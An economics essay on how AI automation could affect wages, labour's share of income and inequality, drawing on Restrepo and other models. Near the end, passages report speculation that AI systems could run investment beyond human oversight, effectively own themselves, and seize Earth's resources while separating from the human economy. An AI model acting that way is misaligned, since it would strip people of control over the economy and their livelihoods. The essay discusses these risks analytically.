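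Wages have risen even while the labour share fell. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In that analysis, automation raises wages until the labour share drops to a certain level, then lowers them. All twelve industrialised countries it covers were still above that level.

The five-year table is an illustration, not a forecast, because computers can't yet do all work and its starting point, where computers match human brains in total computing power, may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain and about 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers. On those figures, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take roughly 12 to 17 years to match eight billion brains. It would take less time if AI can do people's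 work with fewer operations than a brain uses, as it clearly can for some work. The growth rate is also uncertain. Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, when they rose about sixfold, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. But Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips do this work more efficiently. At that rate, the labour share in the example would reach 1 percent in three years.

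Wages stagnate only in the version of the model where compute is the sole source of growth. In an extension, AI also does scientific research, which raises the economy's level of technology, *Z*. Output becomes *Z* times the earlier expression, with the compute used for science subtracted from *Q*. Restrepo doesn't discuss what this does to pay, but his equation implies that the wage becomes *Z A c<sub>s</sub>* and rises as fast as technology does. Technology grows at 1/*β* times the growth rate of compute, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 3, compute that grows 2.5-fold a year raises technology, and pay, by about 36 percent a year. No economy has ever had wage growth like that, and it would require machines to do every part of science. Even with this growth, the labour share falls to zero.

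### Work that AI could do but doesn't

Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the idea, most of what people do for a living is not important enough to replace. Restrepo suggests that the economy might use its compute to master fusion energy or defend against asteroids, and leave large parts of today's labour market unautomated.

But, as with the safety reports in the comparative-advantage example, this work can't pay more than the AI substitute would cost. If replacing an hour of a hotel receptionist's work takes compute that would earn $80 elsewhere, hotels will employ receptionists at $30 but switch to AI if a shortage pushes their pay above $80. Receptionists keep their jobs because there are enough of them to hold wages below the cost of the compute, not because they are better than the machine. If the owners of compute become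 very rich and want many hotel stays, receptionists' pay could rise toward $80 but not past it. Restrepo's slides summarize this as "stable employment but no growing wages".

Restrepo considers one possible exception, work such as sport and live music that people value because a person does it. Computers by definition can't take over this work, but he argues that it has to compete with AI entertainment and would at best give growing wages to a select few.

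This looks rather like delamination, with AI doing the work that drives growth and people running hotels. Unlike in delamination, though, everyone still trades in one market. A hotel receptionist can rent compute at the same price as anyone else, and her pay is tied to that price.

Her work would also add very little to the size of the economy. If half of all workers stopped working in year five of the example, national income would fall by about 0.5 percent, which is what Restrepo's title refers to. Today, he says, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

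### Smooth and jagged transitions

Workers may care more about how the economy gets to this state than about the state itself. Restrepo distinguishes two paths, depending on whether compute or know-how is scarce.

If compute is scarce, AI developers know how to automate a task years before automating it is worthwhile. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to their remaining tasks. Their wages dip for a while each time a task is automated but never jump, and total wages rise throughout. This stage could last longer if a few uses take much of the compute. For example, if laboratories keep buying chips for AI research, fewer are left to replace accountants.

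If know-how is the bottleneck instead, the compute is already available when the algorithm arrives, so the change is sudden. Suppose that in the bread-and-wine economy, nobody knows how to make AI produce wine until there are 10,000 units of compute. By then winemakers earn 5.00 an hour, ten times their pay before AI. When the algorithm appears, output jumps from 1,000 to 2,600, and winemakers' pay immediately falls by 80 percent, to 1.00 an hour. They are still better off than before AI, as Restrepo's theorem requires.

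High pay for a skill that AI lacks is therefore a poor sign that the pay will last. On the jagged path, the last people whose work machines can't do earn the largest premiums, so their pay can also drop the most once machines can do that work.

### When one bottleneck stays human

Now suppose the wine algorithm never arrives, as in the right-hand side of the bread-and-wine table. With a million units of compute, output is only a twenty-fifth of what it would be if AI could make wine, but workers earn 50 times as much. Their share of income stays at half.

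Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, makes this change to Restrepo's equations. Moravec's paradox is the observation that mathematics is easy for computers but walking or folding laundry is hard. Bara assumes that at least one essential physical task needs infinite compute, so only people can ever do it. When physical and cognitive work combine as bread and wine do above, the labour share settles at a constant equal to the weight of physical work in production.

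A task that can be automated, but only with a huge amount of compute, just delays the fall. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22 percent a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and becomes able to take over physical work after 92 years, or after 20 if compute grows at Epoch AI's rate. Bara's table puts the labour share at zero by year 100, which is too abrupt, since Restrepo's formula still gives about 17 percent with the same numbers.

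If tasks complement each other more strongly than bread and wine do, labour's share of income rises instead of holding steady. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can never do 5 percent of tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten classroom. With their baseline *σ* of 0.3, infinite automation of the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent, and capital's share of income falls to zero, leaving all income to workers.

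So a small difference in what machines can ultimately do determines whether the labour share ends up at zero or 100 percent, and we can't tell from present data which case we are in. Jones and Tonetti simulate the US economy with machines improving at their historical pace, and vary only whether people keep a few tasks for ever. Economic growth is almost identical in every version for the next 75 years. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the versions diverge much sooner. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030, and if machines can do everything, incomes become infinite before 2060. The model no longer describes a possible economy at that point, but the result shows how much depends on the pace of improvement.

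### What economists disagree about

Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, cover most of the range of wage outcomes in a single model. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on whether investment, which gives workers more capital to work with, outpaces automation, which makes labour more abundant in the remaining tasks. Wages can rise forever if human work has no upper limit of complexity and automation is slow enough, but they collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it.

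Wages can collapse before full automation. In one simulation, workers receive nearly all the gains until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, and then wages plummet. Rising wages during the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence against a later fall. Shortages of resources in fixed supply, such as land, make the decline worse.

Economists also dispute the elasticity of substitution (*σ*). In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share only if *σ* between labour and AI is above 1, and raises it if *σ* is below 1. According to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most estimates of *σ* between labour and capital are well below 1, which would seem to favour workers.

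Past estimates of how easily machines replace workers describe how firms responded to machines that could do only some tasks. A machine that can do everything a particular worker does is a perfect substitute for her, however badly one task substitutes for another. Restrepo's result holds for any elasticity of substitution between tasks. Past estimates are therefore a reasonable guide as long as people keep some essential tasks, but are of little use if they don't.

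Complementarity between tasks protects workers in the weak-link models, but it may have the opposite effect once AI learns from the work it observes. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve at a task as data from doing it accumulate. When tasks complement one another, buyers keep paying for the tasks that machines can't yet do well, and people keep doing them. Their work produces the data that machines need to learn those tasks and take them over. If the elasticity *σ* is below 1/*η*, where *η* measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity, machines eventually do everything, and wages rise for a time and then stagnate. If *σ* is above 1/*η*, capital concentrates in the tasks with the most data, people keep doing the rest, and wages grow without limit.

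If data from one task also help machines with related tasks, full automation eventually follows regardless of the elasticity, but progress can be uneven for a long time. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core of data-rich industries that automate quickly and supply one another with data, while people still do most of the work in the periphery. Unless the capital stock also grows, people's share of tasks shrinks ever more slowly towards the end, leaving a long tail of jobs that machines could do but not cheaply enough.

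For people working today, the timing of these changes matters as much as the long-run outcome. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Restrepo's results describe the limit as compute goes to infinity. Both can be right, since the economy could behave as Jones describes for several decades before it approaches Restrepo's limit.

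Like the models of firms, Restrepo's model rules out withholding and does not specify who owns the compute. He suggests that governments could tax the income from compute to pay for a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. If every household owned an equal part of the compute in the five-year example, the average household's income would rise 49-fold while the labour share fell to 1 percent.

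## Could people end up poorer if they can still work for one another?

Most households own little compute, so their main concern is whether their wages could fall. There is a strong argument that wages can't fall far, because people could ignore AI and go on working for one another as they did before it existed.

The argument that people would not end up poorer has four premises: people keep their skills; they keep the land, energy and tools they used before; the old methods of production still work; and nobody stops them from trading among themselves. If all four are true, people can still produce everything they used to. This fallback economy would guarantee them at least their former income, and they would deal with AI companies only when that paid better. The argument holds however capable AI becomes, even if the AI tier separates completely from the human economy, as long as people's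 resources are left alone.

### A zone without AGI

This argument is the basis of Restrepo's proof that workers as a group earn no less than they did before AGI. Suppose the whole workforce used to earn $5 trillion a year, and 1 percent of it, with the same mix of skills as the rest, moves to a "no-AGI zone" to work in the old way. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so this group produces 1 percent of the old total, or $50 billion. If they had earned only $40 billion in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output by $10 billion. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so this gain is impossible. The group must therefore earn at least $50 billion in the AGI economy.

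Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing economies that differ only in their technology. Average wages are higher in the more advanced economy if there are constant returns to scale and perfect competition, the interest rate is the same in both economies, and machines and other investment goods are no more expensive relative to consumer goods in the more advanced one. Even if investment goods are relatively more expensive there, at least one kind of worker gains. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) calls this a clean theoretical result that even researchers on automation tend to overlook.

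However, average pay can rise while most workers get poorer. Suppose ten workers earn $50,000 each, and AI then lowers the pay of nine to $30,000 and raises the tenth's to $250,000. Average pay rises by 4 percent, though nine people have lost 40 percent of their income. The nine can't recover their old incomes by moving to a no-AGI zone, because the old way of working also needs the tenth worker, who would have to give up $200,000 a year to join them. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Philip Trammell similarly observes that a few top entertainers could hold up labour's share of income while everyone else's share kept falling.

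Restrepo also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Today's workers already earn more because of computers, so the people in the zone would have to take today's computers with them to match today's pay. In *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find it unclear whether workers would gain from going from today's partial automation to full automation.

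### When AI owners outbid people for land and energy

Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production needs some other scarce resource, because a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. People could then become poorer even if they were as productive as ever.

Suppose a carpenter earns $50,000 a year from her neighbours. After AI arrives, she builds as many cupboards an hour as before and charges the same, since her customers are no richer. But AI companies want land for data centres and electricity to run them, so rents double and energy prices triple. Food, which takes both land and energy to produce, costs 50 percent more. Meanwhile, automated factories cut the price of manufactured goods by 80 percent.

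| What the carpenter buys in a year | Cost before AI | Cost of the same things after |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Energy | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Food | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Manufactured goods | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Neighbours' services | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $72,000 |

Her income now covers 69 percent of what she used to buy. Even if manufactured goods were free, it would cover only 71 percent. Her loss would be somewhat smaller than this because she could buy more of what had become cheap, but goods such as televisions are poor substitutes for a heated room.

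Restrepo has two answers to this kind of example. First, AI may help expand the supply of land and energy, which would hold prices down. Second, the extra rent is somebody's income, so wages and land rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The second answer is right about people as a group but doesn't help a tenant. If the carpenter had a fixed mortgage on the same house, her old way of life would cost $57,000 instead of $72,000, and her land would also be worth more.

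### When capital leaves

Most people also work with equipment that someone else owns. Suppose 100 workers share 100 units of capital, such as vans and workshops, and their output is the square root of workers times capital. They produce 100, and in a competitive market the workers receive half of it, or 0.50 each. The owners receive 0.50 for each unit of capital. Then data centres offer 2.00 a unit. The owners move capital to the data centres until each unit left with the workers also earns 2.00, which happens when 6.25 units remain. The workers' output falls to 25 and their pay to 0.125 each, a drop of 75 percent.

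In *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes "decreasing returns to scale"*, an online exchange about a model of this kind, one participant remarks that workers would do far better if they walled themselves off. They would, but only if they could also keep the capital, which belongs to other people. If the workers merely agreed to trade with one another, the owners would move their capital elsewhere. If the workers owned a quarter of the capital, they would break even, because the higher return on it would exactly replace their lost wages.

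Caselli and Manning assume a steady interest rate, which rules out capital becoming more expensive for ordinary businesses. They see no clear reason for new technology to change the rate, but they compare economies that have stopped growing. In most standard models, faster growth means higher interest rates, so capital could become more expensive if AI speeds up growth. It would become cheaper again if owners built enough new capital to bring returns down, but it would stay expensive if data centres could absorb any amount at the same high return. Caselli and Manning also find that wages can fall if new technology lets firms charge larger mark-ups, which makes concentration a threat to wages as well as to equality.

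### Fewer customers and fewer experts

Assuming constant returns also leaves out the advantage a large fallback economy has over a small one. If a vaccine plant costs $1 billion a year to run, 100 million people can fund it for $10 each, but five million would have to pay $200 each. Everyone who leaves the fallback economy for a better deal with AI companies therefore raises costs for those who remain. Even though each person may be right to leave, those who stay can end up worse off than before AI.

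Skills are also easier to lose than the argument assumes. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine, and ten years later people become the better choice again because compute has more valuable uses. By then, medical schools and the courses that prepare students for them have declined. Doctors who lost their jobs would keep their training for life, but they wouldn't pass it on. The fallback economy would therefore protect people best in the first years after AI took over their work, and less well once those who had done it without AI began to retire.

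### Could wages fall below subsistence?

The best-known case for much lower wages appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard equation for output,

*Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup> W<sup>c</sup>*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, and nobody can make more land. If AGI can do everything a person can, each AGI system counts as another worker in *L*. Adding workers lowers the value of the last one unless capital, land and technology keep up.

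This example uses exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, which are invented but not outlandish. If AI multiplies the workforce tenfold before anyone builds more factories and railways, wages fall by 60 percent. If capital grows at the same rate as the workforce, only the fixed supply of land holds wages down, and its effect is much weaker. A thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves wages, and cutting wages to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase. Better technology could easily outweigh land's effect for a long time. Land would matter more if other inputs were poor substitutes for it, because its share of costs would then rise as it became scarce.

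Barnett agrees that technology may keep wages up for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. But he argues that it can't do so forever, since productivity growth of even 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he argues, more AGI means lower wages. In past farming societies, hunger limited how far wages could fall because the population shrank when pay no longer fed it. That limit would disappear with AGI systems, which would keep working for as little as their energy costs. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

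Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter The Roots of Progress, replied within a week in *The future of humanity is in management*. Crawford objects that Barnett describes people who can't afford food and says only at the end that he expects most of them to live well on other income. He also asks why Barnett counts AI as labour rather than capital. Power looms and trains replaced workers too, yet wages rose, partly because the machines still needed operators. Crawford expects AI to take over gradually. He thinks doctors will keep their jobs for a long time because the law requires them to be licensed, their mistakes can do serious harm and patients want a human doctor. He expects other workers to move up to supervising AI agents, then to running companies of them, and finally to something like a seat on the board. He thinks it absurd to worry about wages at the limits of technology, in a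 civilisation that has colonised the galaxy.

Whether AI still needs people matters more than whether economists call it labour or capital. While it does, Crawford's examples support his view. But he accepts that AI may eventually be good enough to be chief executive, and like Barnett, he expects people to live mainly from what they own after that. His remark about the galaxy answers Barnett's long-run argument but not the 20-year estimate, because a shortage of factories could lower wages long before technology reached any limit.

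One of Crawford's readers argued that if the land that feeds you could instead run AI systems that do your job many times over, you won't be able to afford that land on your wages. Another answered that data centres can go where people can't live, such as on platforms at sea, and that it would take an enormous number of data centres to make people short of land.

### Comparative advantage and horses

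Comparative advantage guarantees only that trading with AI won't leave people worse off than they would be in the fallback economy, their alternative to that trade. If rents and energy prices have pushed the fallback economy below subsistence, people can gain from every trade they make with AI and still go hungry. According to *What about the horses*, several critics concede that human labour will keep some value after AGI but think it may be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive.

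Noahpinion offers a more careful version of the optimistic case. Suppose an hour of compute produces $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work and $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. The compute is then better used for engineering, while the human sees the patient. This protects the doctor's job as long as AI is limited by something only AI needs, such as chips. But people need land and energy to live, and if those are what limit AI, its owners can outbid people for them.

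Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* lists land and electricity among the things that will keep compute scarce and human work valuable. But the same shortage that makes AI expensive also raises workers' rents. Smith thinks chips are the tighter limit, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. Even so, he now thinks his own argument supports legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

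Horses are the standard example of workers whose comparative advantage did not save them. *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on England, where the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it "did not pay for their feed". Earlier technology had been good for horses, so an optimist in 1880 could have cited a century of evidence that they would keep their jobs. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped so much more.

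But people differ from horses in ways that matter here. Horses owned no pasture, so they had no fallback economy. They couldn't save, learn a trade or vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. Albrecht adds in *You are not a horse* that the comparison assumes AI will be a perfect substitute for people, which is the point in dispute. AGI might also cut people's cost of living far more than tractors cut the cost of keeping a horse. The horses' fate is therefore a fair warning for people with no property or government support, but a poor guide to what would happen to people who own land.

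### Pensions, shares and public transfers

Falling wages need not make people poor if they have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse and living standards to soar, because people will live on investments, property and public money. They compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up 6 percent of its workforce and receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month while migrants do most of the work. If full automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, they calculate, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. (They write for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible.)

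Some people think even small investments will be enough for a comfortable retirement. The carpenter needs another $22,000 a year to live as she did before. At a return of 5 percent, that would take $440,000 of savings, but at 20 percent it would take only $110,000. The high returns that draw capital away from ordinary workplaces also reduce the savings she needs. But $5,000 in the bank would earn her $1,000 a year even at 20 percent, so people with almost no savings would need transfers.

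Barnett and colleagues expect governments to support people through social spending. Such spending in rich countries has grown from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now. The rich would presumably have stopped this growth if they could, so Barnett and colleagues infer that the rich have limited political power.

Rudolf, a LessWrong writer who argues that capital will matter more than ever after AGI, doubts that this history is a good guide. Like Carvalho, he argues that those in power have less incentive to look after people whose work they no longer need. If AI ran the economy and the army, people would depend on the state's goodwill. Rudolf also points out that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, and that even generous countries rarely extend benefits to foreigners. Qatar, for example, gives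 its migrant workers few of the benefits its citizens receive.

He thinks universal incomes or a little charity from the very rich could prevent hunger, and he worries more that society would stop changing. At present, talent is hard to buy because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. By contrast, anyone who can pay for the chips can copy an AI that is a brilliant researcher. People who own capital when AI replaces labour would therefore keep a permanent advantage, and everyone else would lose the usual ways to overtake them.

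*AGI will not make labor worthless* rejects Rudolf's starting point and argues that people's work will keep its value. Crawford's essay suggests another objection, that a company of AI agents needs little capital to start, so many more people could become owners. Rudolf answers that investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups directly, without human founders. This depends on whether founders still contribute something investors can't rent, and for now they clearly do.

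Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, share Rudolf's concern about lasting inequality. They argue that when machines needed people to operate them, a rich family that kept accumulating machines also raised wages, because machines are worth less without enough workers to use them. Full automation would remove that check, and the most patient investors would own an ever larger share of everything. They see a progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and it would have to apply in every country because owners could move their capital out of any one country that taxed it. Albrecht disputes both the premise that labour's share will fall to zero and the case for the tax in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*.

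Rudolf's argument about incentives also suggests that shares would protect people better than transfers would. A parliament that no longer needed its citizens' work could cut a universal income with a single vote. To take their shares, it would have to weaken the property rights that the largest owners also depend on. But people would have to be given those shares first, and workers can bargain for them more effectively while employers still need their work.

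## Could AI-run firms trade mainly with each other?

Shares would support people only as long as AI companies stayed profitable, and a common objection says they couldn't. Firms need customers and customers need wages, so an AI sector that put everyone out of work would ruin itself too. If that is right, AI companies would go bankrupt before they could fully separate from the human economy.

The objection rests on what economists call the circular flow of income. Firms pay households for their work, households spend the money on what firms make, and firms use it to pay households again. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and pay for work is about 60 percent, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

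But wages are only one source of the spending that firms need, and the buyers can be other firms. If a café replaces a barista who earned $40,000 a year with a machine that costs $10,000, the machine's maker receives $10,000, and the café's owner or its customers keep the other $30,000. All of that money can still buy something. The owner might spend her share on restaurant meals or on a second machine, and either way some firm makes a sale.

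### An AI sector that buys from itself

Suppose an AI sector consists of three industries, which make chips, power and software. At constant prices, every $2 they spend on inputs in one year becomes $3 of output the next. Half of that $2 goes to chips, a quarter to power and a quarter to software. Households buy $20 billion of power and software from the sector each year, and pay for it by selling the sector $20 billion of maintenance work and land use. The AI firms spend the rest of their revenue on one another's products.

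| Year | Chips sold to AI firms | Power sold to AI firms | Software sold to AI firms | Sold to households | Total sales | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40bn | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn | $100bn | 20% |
| 1 | $50bn | $25bn | $25bn | $20bn | $120bn | 16.7% |
| 5 | $172bn | $86bn | $86bn | $20bn | $364bn | 5.5% |
| 10 | $1,173bn | $587bn | $587bn | $20bn | $2,367bn | 0.8% |

The sector grows almost 24-fold in ten years without selling any more to people. It would grow faster if households' purchases from the sector and their work for it both shrank by a tenth every year, because the AI firms would have more output left to reinvest. Sales in year five would then be $409 billion instead of $364 billion.

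Average growth of about 37 percent a year is a generous assumption, but the pattern could hold with slower growth, as long as each dollar of inputs yields a dollar of output plus enough to cover what households take. The sector must also make its own inputs. If every extra chip required another hour of human work, household income would grow along with the sector.

Alexander's steel and robot companies form the same kind of loop, which he thought could arise only by accident or drift. In this example, the sector always serves people, but the loop comes to dominate because the firms reinvest while households buy no more than before.

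### Who would keep spending?

Someone has to choose to spend $80 billion on chips, power and software rather than on consumer goods. The sector in the example shrinks unless at least two-thirds of its output goes back into production. If retired people owned it and lived on the dividends, they might well take out more than a third, and household spending would recover. Separation therefore requires owners who want something other than consumption. For example, a founder might want to run the largest company in the world, or a government might want more compute than a rival state has.

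AI systems might also direct the spending themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects companies to let AI choose their investments and suppliers, because those that insist on human approval will lose to faster rivals. People couldn't oversee so many decisions at such speed, and some AI systems may in effect own themselves. In the milder outcome, people remain well off through shares or public payments, while almost all economic activity goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. In the worse one, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains for goods that take a lot of resources to make. Some necessities might then become impossible to buy, even if entertainment stayed cheap.

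The argument about speed is more convincing for purchasing than for ownership. A fund manager makes thousands of trades that her clients never see, but they can still take their money out. Similarly, shareholders who can't follow an AI-run company's daily business could vote once a year for a larger dividend. They would lose that power only if they couldn't tell that the company had stopped serving them, or if the law or the company's structure kept them from acting. But companies that reinvested everything would outgrow those that paid dividends, so most of the sector could eventually belong to owners who never asked for dividends.

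The idea of a "separation equilibrium" is more hopeful, since the two economies would part peacefully. Superintelligent AI would work too fast, and in ways too complex, for people to take part. It would come to want things that people don't value (the essay proposing the idea calls one of them "hyperwaffles"), and would move to the deep ocean, orbit or asteroids. People would keep selling each other food, care, crafts and art. On this view, the main danger comes from trying to keep AI inside the human economy, where it would have to compete for resources it could otherwise ignore.

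Several readers objected that both economies need the same matter and energy. An AI that starts on Earth will find Earth's resources the easiest to reach, and people could hardly stop it from taking them. One reader thought it at least as likely that a growing AI would block out the sun for a year, or even ten, to get more computing power. The essay's author replied that Earth holds only 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass and energy, so people need only be slightly harder to take apart than everything else. An AI might therefore not need Earth in the long run, but that gives it no reason to leave Earth until last. The author accepts that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and that separation would fail if AI ran short of resources early. Even a successful separation would bring people little beyond perhaps the occasional cure for a disease, so the author thinks it would be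 best not to build superintelligence at all.

The writer Forrest Landry describes a route to separation that depends on investors. Companies first automate customer service, because it is expensive and nobody enjoys dealing with abusive customers. Next they automate sales and marketing, and then the engineers automate their own jobs. The venture capitalists who own these companies notice that the executives have nothing left to manage, and set up companies with no staff. Finally, their AI picks the most profitable business plans, so the investors no longer read proposals. A "hardware economy" grows separately from the human one, and apart from perhaps a few trillionaires, hardly anyone's needs affect what it produces.

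Each of Landry's steps raises somebody's profits, which makes the sequence more plausible than a sudden departure for the asteroids. But until the last step, it describes a concentration of wealth, because the trillionaires can still spend their profits on whatever they like. The hardware economy would separate from people completely only if the trillionaires also stopped taking money out.

### Would lost wages bring down the AI sector too?

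Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) describes a hypothetical crash caused by lost wages. The investment-research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and the workers spend less, so companies that sell to them cut more staff and buy more AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, while an AI agent does her old job for $200 a month. Because the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 or 4 percent. By mid-2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak, and lenders doubt whether even their safest borrowers can repay their mortgages.

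The memo calls the missing money "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. It also describes chip makers with record revenues and data-centre companies that keep building while everyone else suffers. Up to that point, the memo describes these companies separating from the rest of the economy as much as it describes a collapse.

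The economist Brian Albrecht objects to Citrini's idea of "ghost GDP" in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. In one of Citrini's examples, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that staff lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Albrecht adds that falling prices are the natural brake Citrini says doesn't exist, because people buy more of what gets cheaper.

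His accounting is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump. If owners save their extra income and nobody borrows it to invest, firms sell less, cut production and pay out less, until income has fallen to match spending. An AI boom might also be too small to fill the gap. Cloud companies in the scenario spend $600 to $800 billion a year on data centres, while consumers account for nearly $20 trillion of the $28 trillion US economy. A 4 percent fall in consumer spending would cancel out a doubling of that investment. The accounting also doesn't show that people keep their incomes, since even in a completely separated economy every dollar of output would be income to the owners of AI firms.

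In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith complains that Citrini uses no explicit economic model, so readers can't tell why the economy crashes in its scenario. He can think of two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could cause a crash, but he considers both unlikely and thinks governments would know how to respond. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also rejects the scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citadel argues that it requires wages to collapse and owners to spend none of their profits, which has never happened. The firm also expects mass automation to drive up the price of compute until people become cheaper again for some tasks.

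Lichtenberg mentions a precedent that fits neither side very well. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause, after Karl Marx's collaborator. Evidently, an economy can grow for decades without crashing even when its workers don't share in the growth.

### The AI layoff trap

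The model that Citrini lacks appeared a week or so later. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms that can all see their customers disappearing would go on laying them off. Their answer depends on six quantities:

- *w* is a worker's wage, and *c* is the cost of the AI that could replace her, so a replacement saves *s = w − c*.
- *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
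- *η* is the share of lost wages that new jobs or public support replace.
- *N* is the number of firms, all the same size.
- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it.

Each replacement costs the industry *ℓ = λ(1 − η)w* in sales. The firm that makes the replacement keeps the whole saving but bears only *ℓ/N* of the lost sales, so it automates a fraction of its jobs equal to

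*(s − ℓ/N) / k*

whereas the firms' combined profits would be highest at

*(s − ℓ) / k*

This example assumes seven firms and a wage of $100,000, and takes its other values from the paper's illustration. AI costs $30,000 per worker replaced, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their pay. Replacing a worker then saves a firm $70,000 and costs the industry $35,000 in sales, but only $5,000 of that loss falls on that firm. Each firm replaces 65 percent of its workers, and workers' income falls by 45.5 percent. If the seven could act as one, they would replace only 35 percent, workers' income would fall by 24.5 percent, and the firms would gain nearly four times as much from AI.

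Each firm would replace 65 percent of its workers even if it foresaw the consequences, because that is its most profitable choice whatever the other six do. If the firms agreed to automate less, each would have a reason to cheat. A universal basic income would keep people fed but wouldn't change the choice, since a firm's customers would receive it whether or not the firm automated. A tax of $30,000 on each automated job would reduce the share replaced to 35 percent. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent without a tax because all the lost sales would be its own, so concentration protects workers in this one respect.

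But the model covers a single industry, and money that leaves it can still be spent elsewhere in the economy. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Even if they spent half their profits on those products, the firms would still replace 61 percent of workers, so the trap remains within the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it would be worse in an economy with many industries, since laid-off workers spend less on everything. That is true of the workers, but the owners also spend or invest their profits. If that money goes into chips and data centres, the trap could shrink the industries that serve people and expand the ones that serve AI.

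Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since cheaper production should raise profits. They add that layoffs are not yet large enough for this effect to show, and that it will never show if new jobs appear fast enough.

### What decides between collapse and separation?

Both stories begin with the same layoffs but differ in what owners do with the money that used to be wages. In the input-output example, the AI firms buy all the output that households don't. Suppose a stock-market panic makes them buy only $60 billion of one another's products in year 0 instead of $80 billion. Then $20 billion of output goes unsold, and the next year's output falls to $90 billion instead of rising to $120 billion. If the panic lasts, the sector keeps shrinking.

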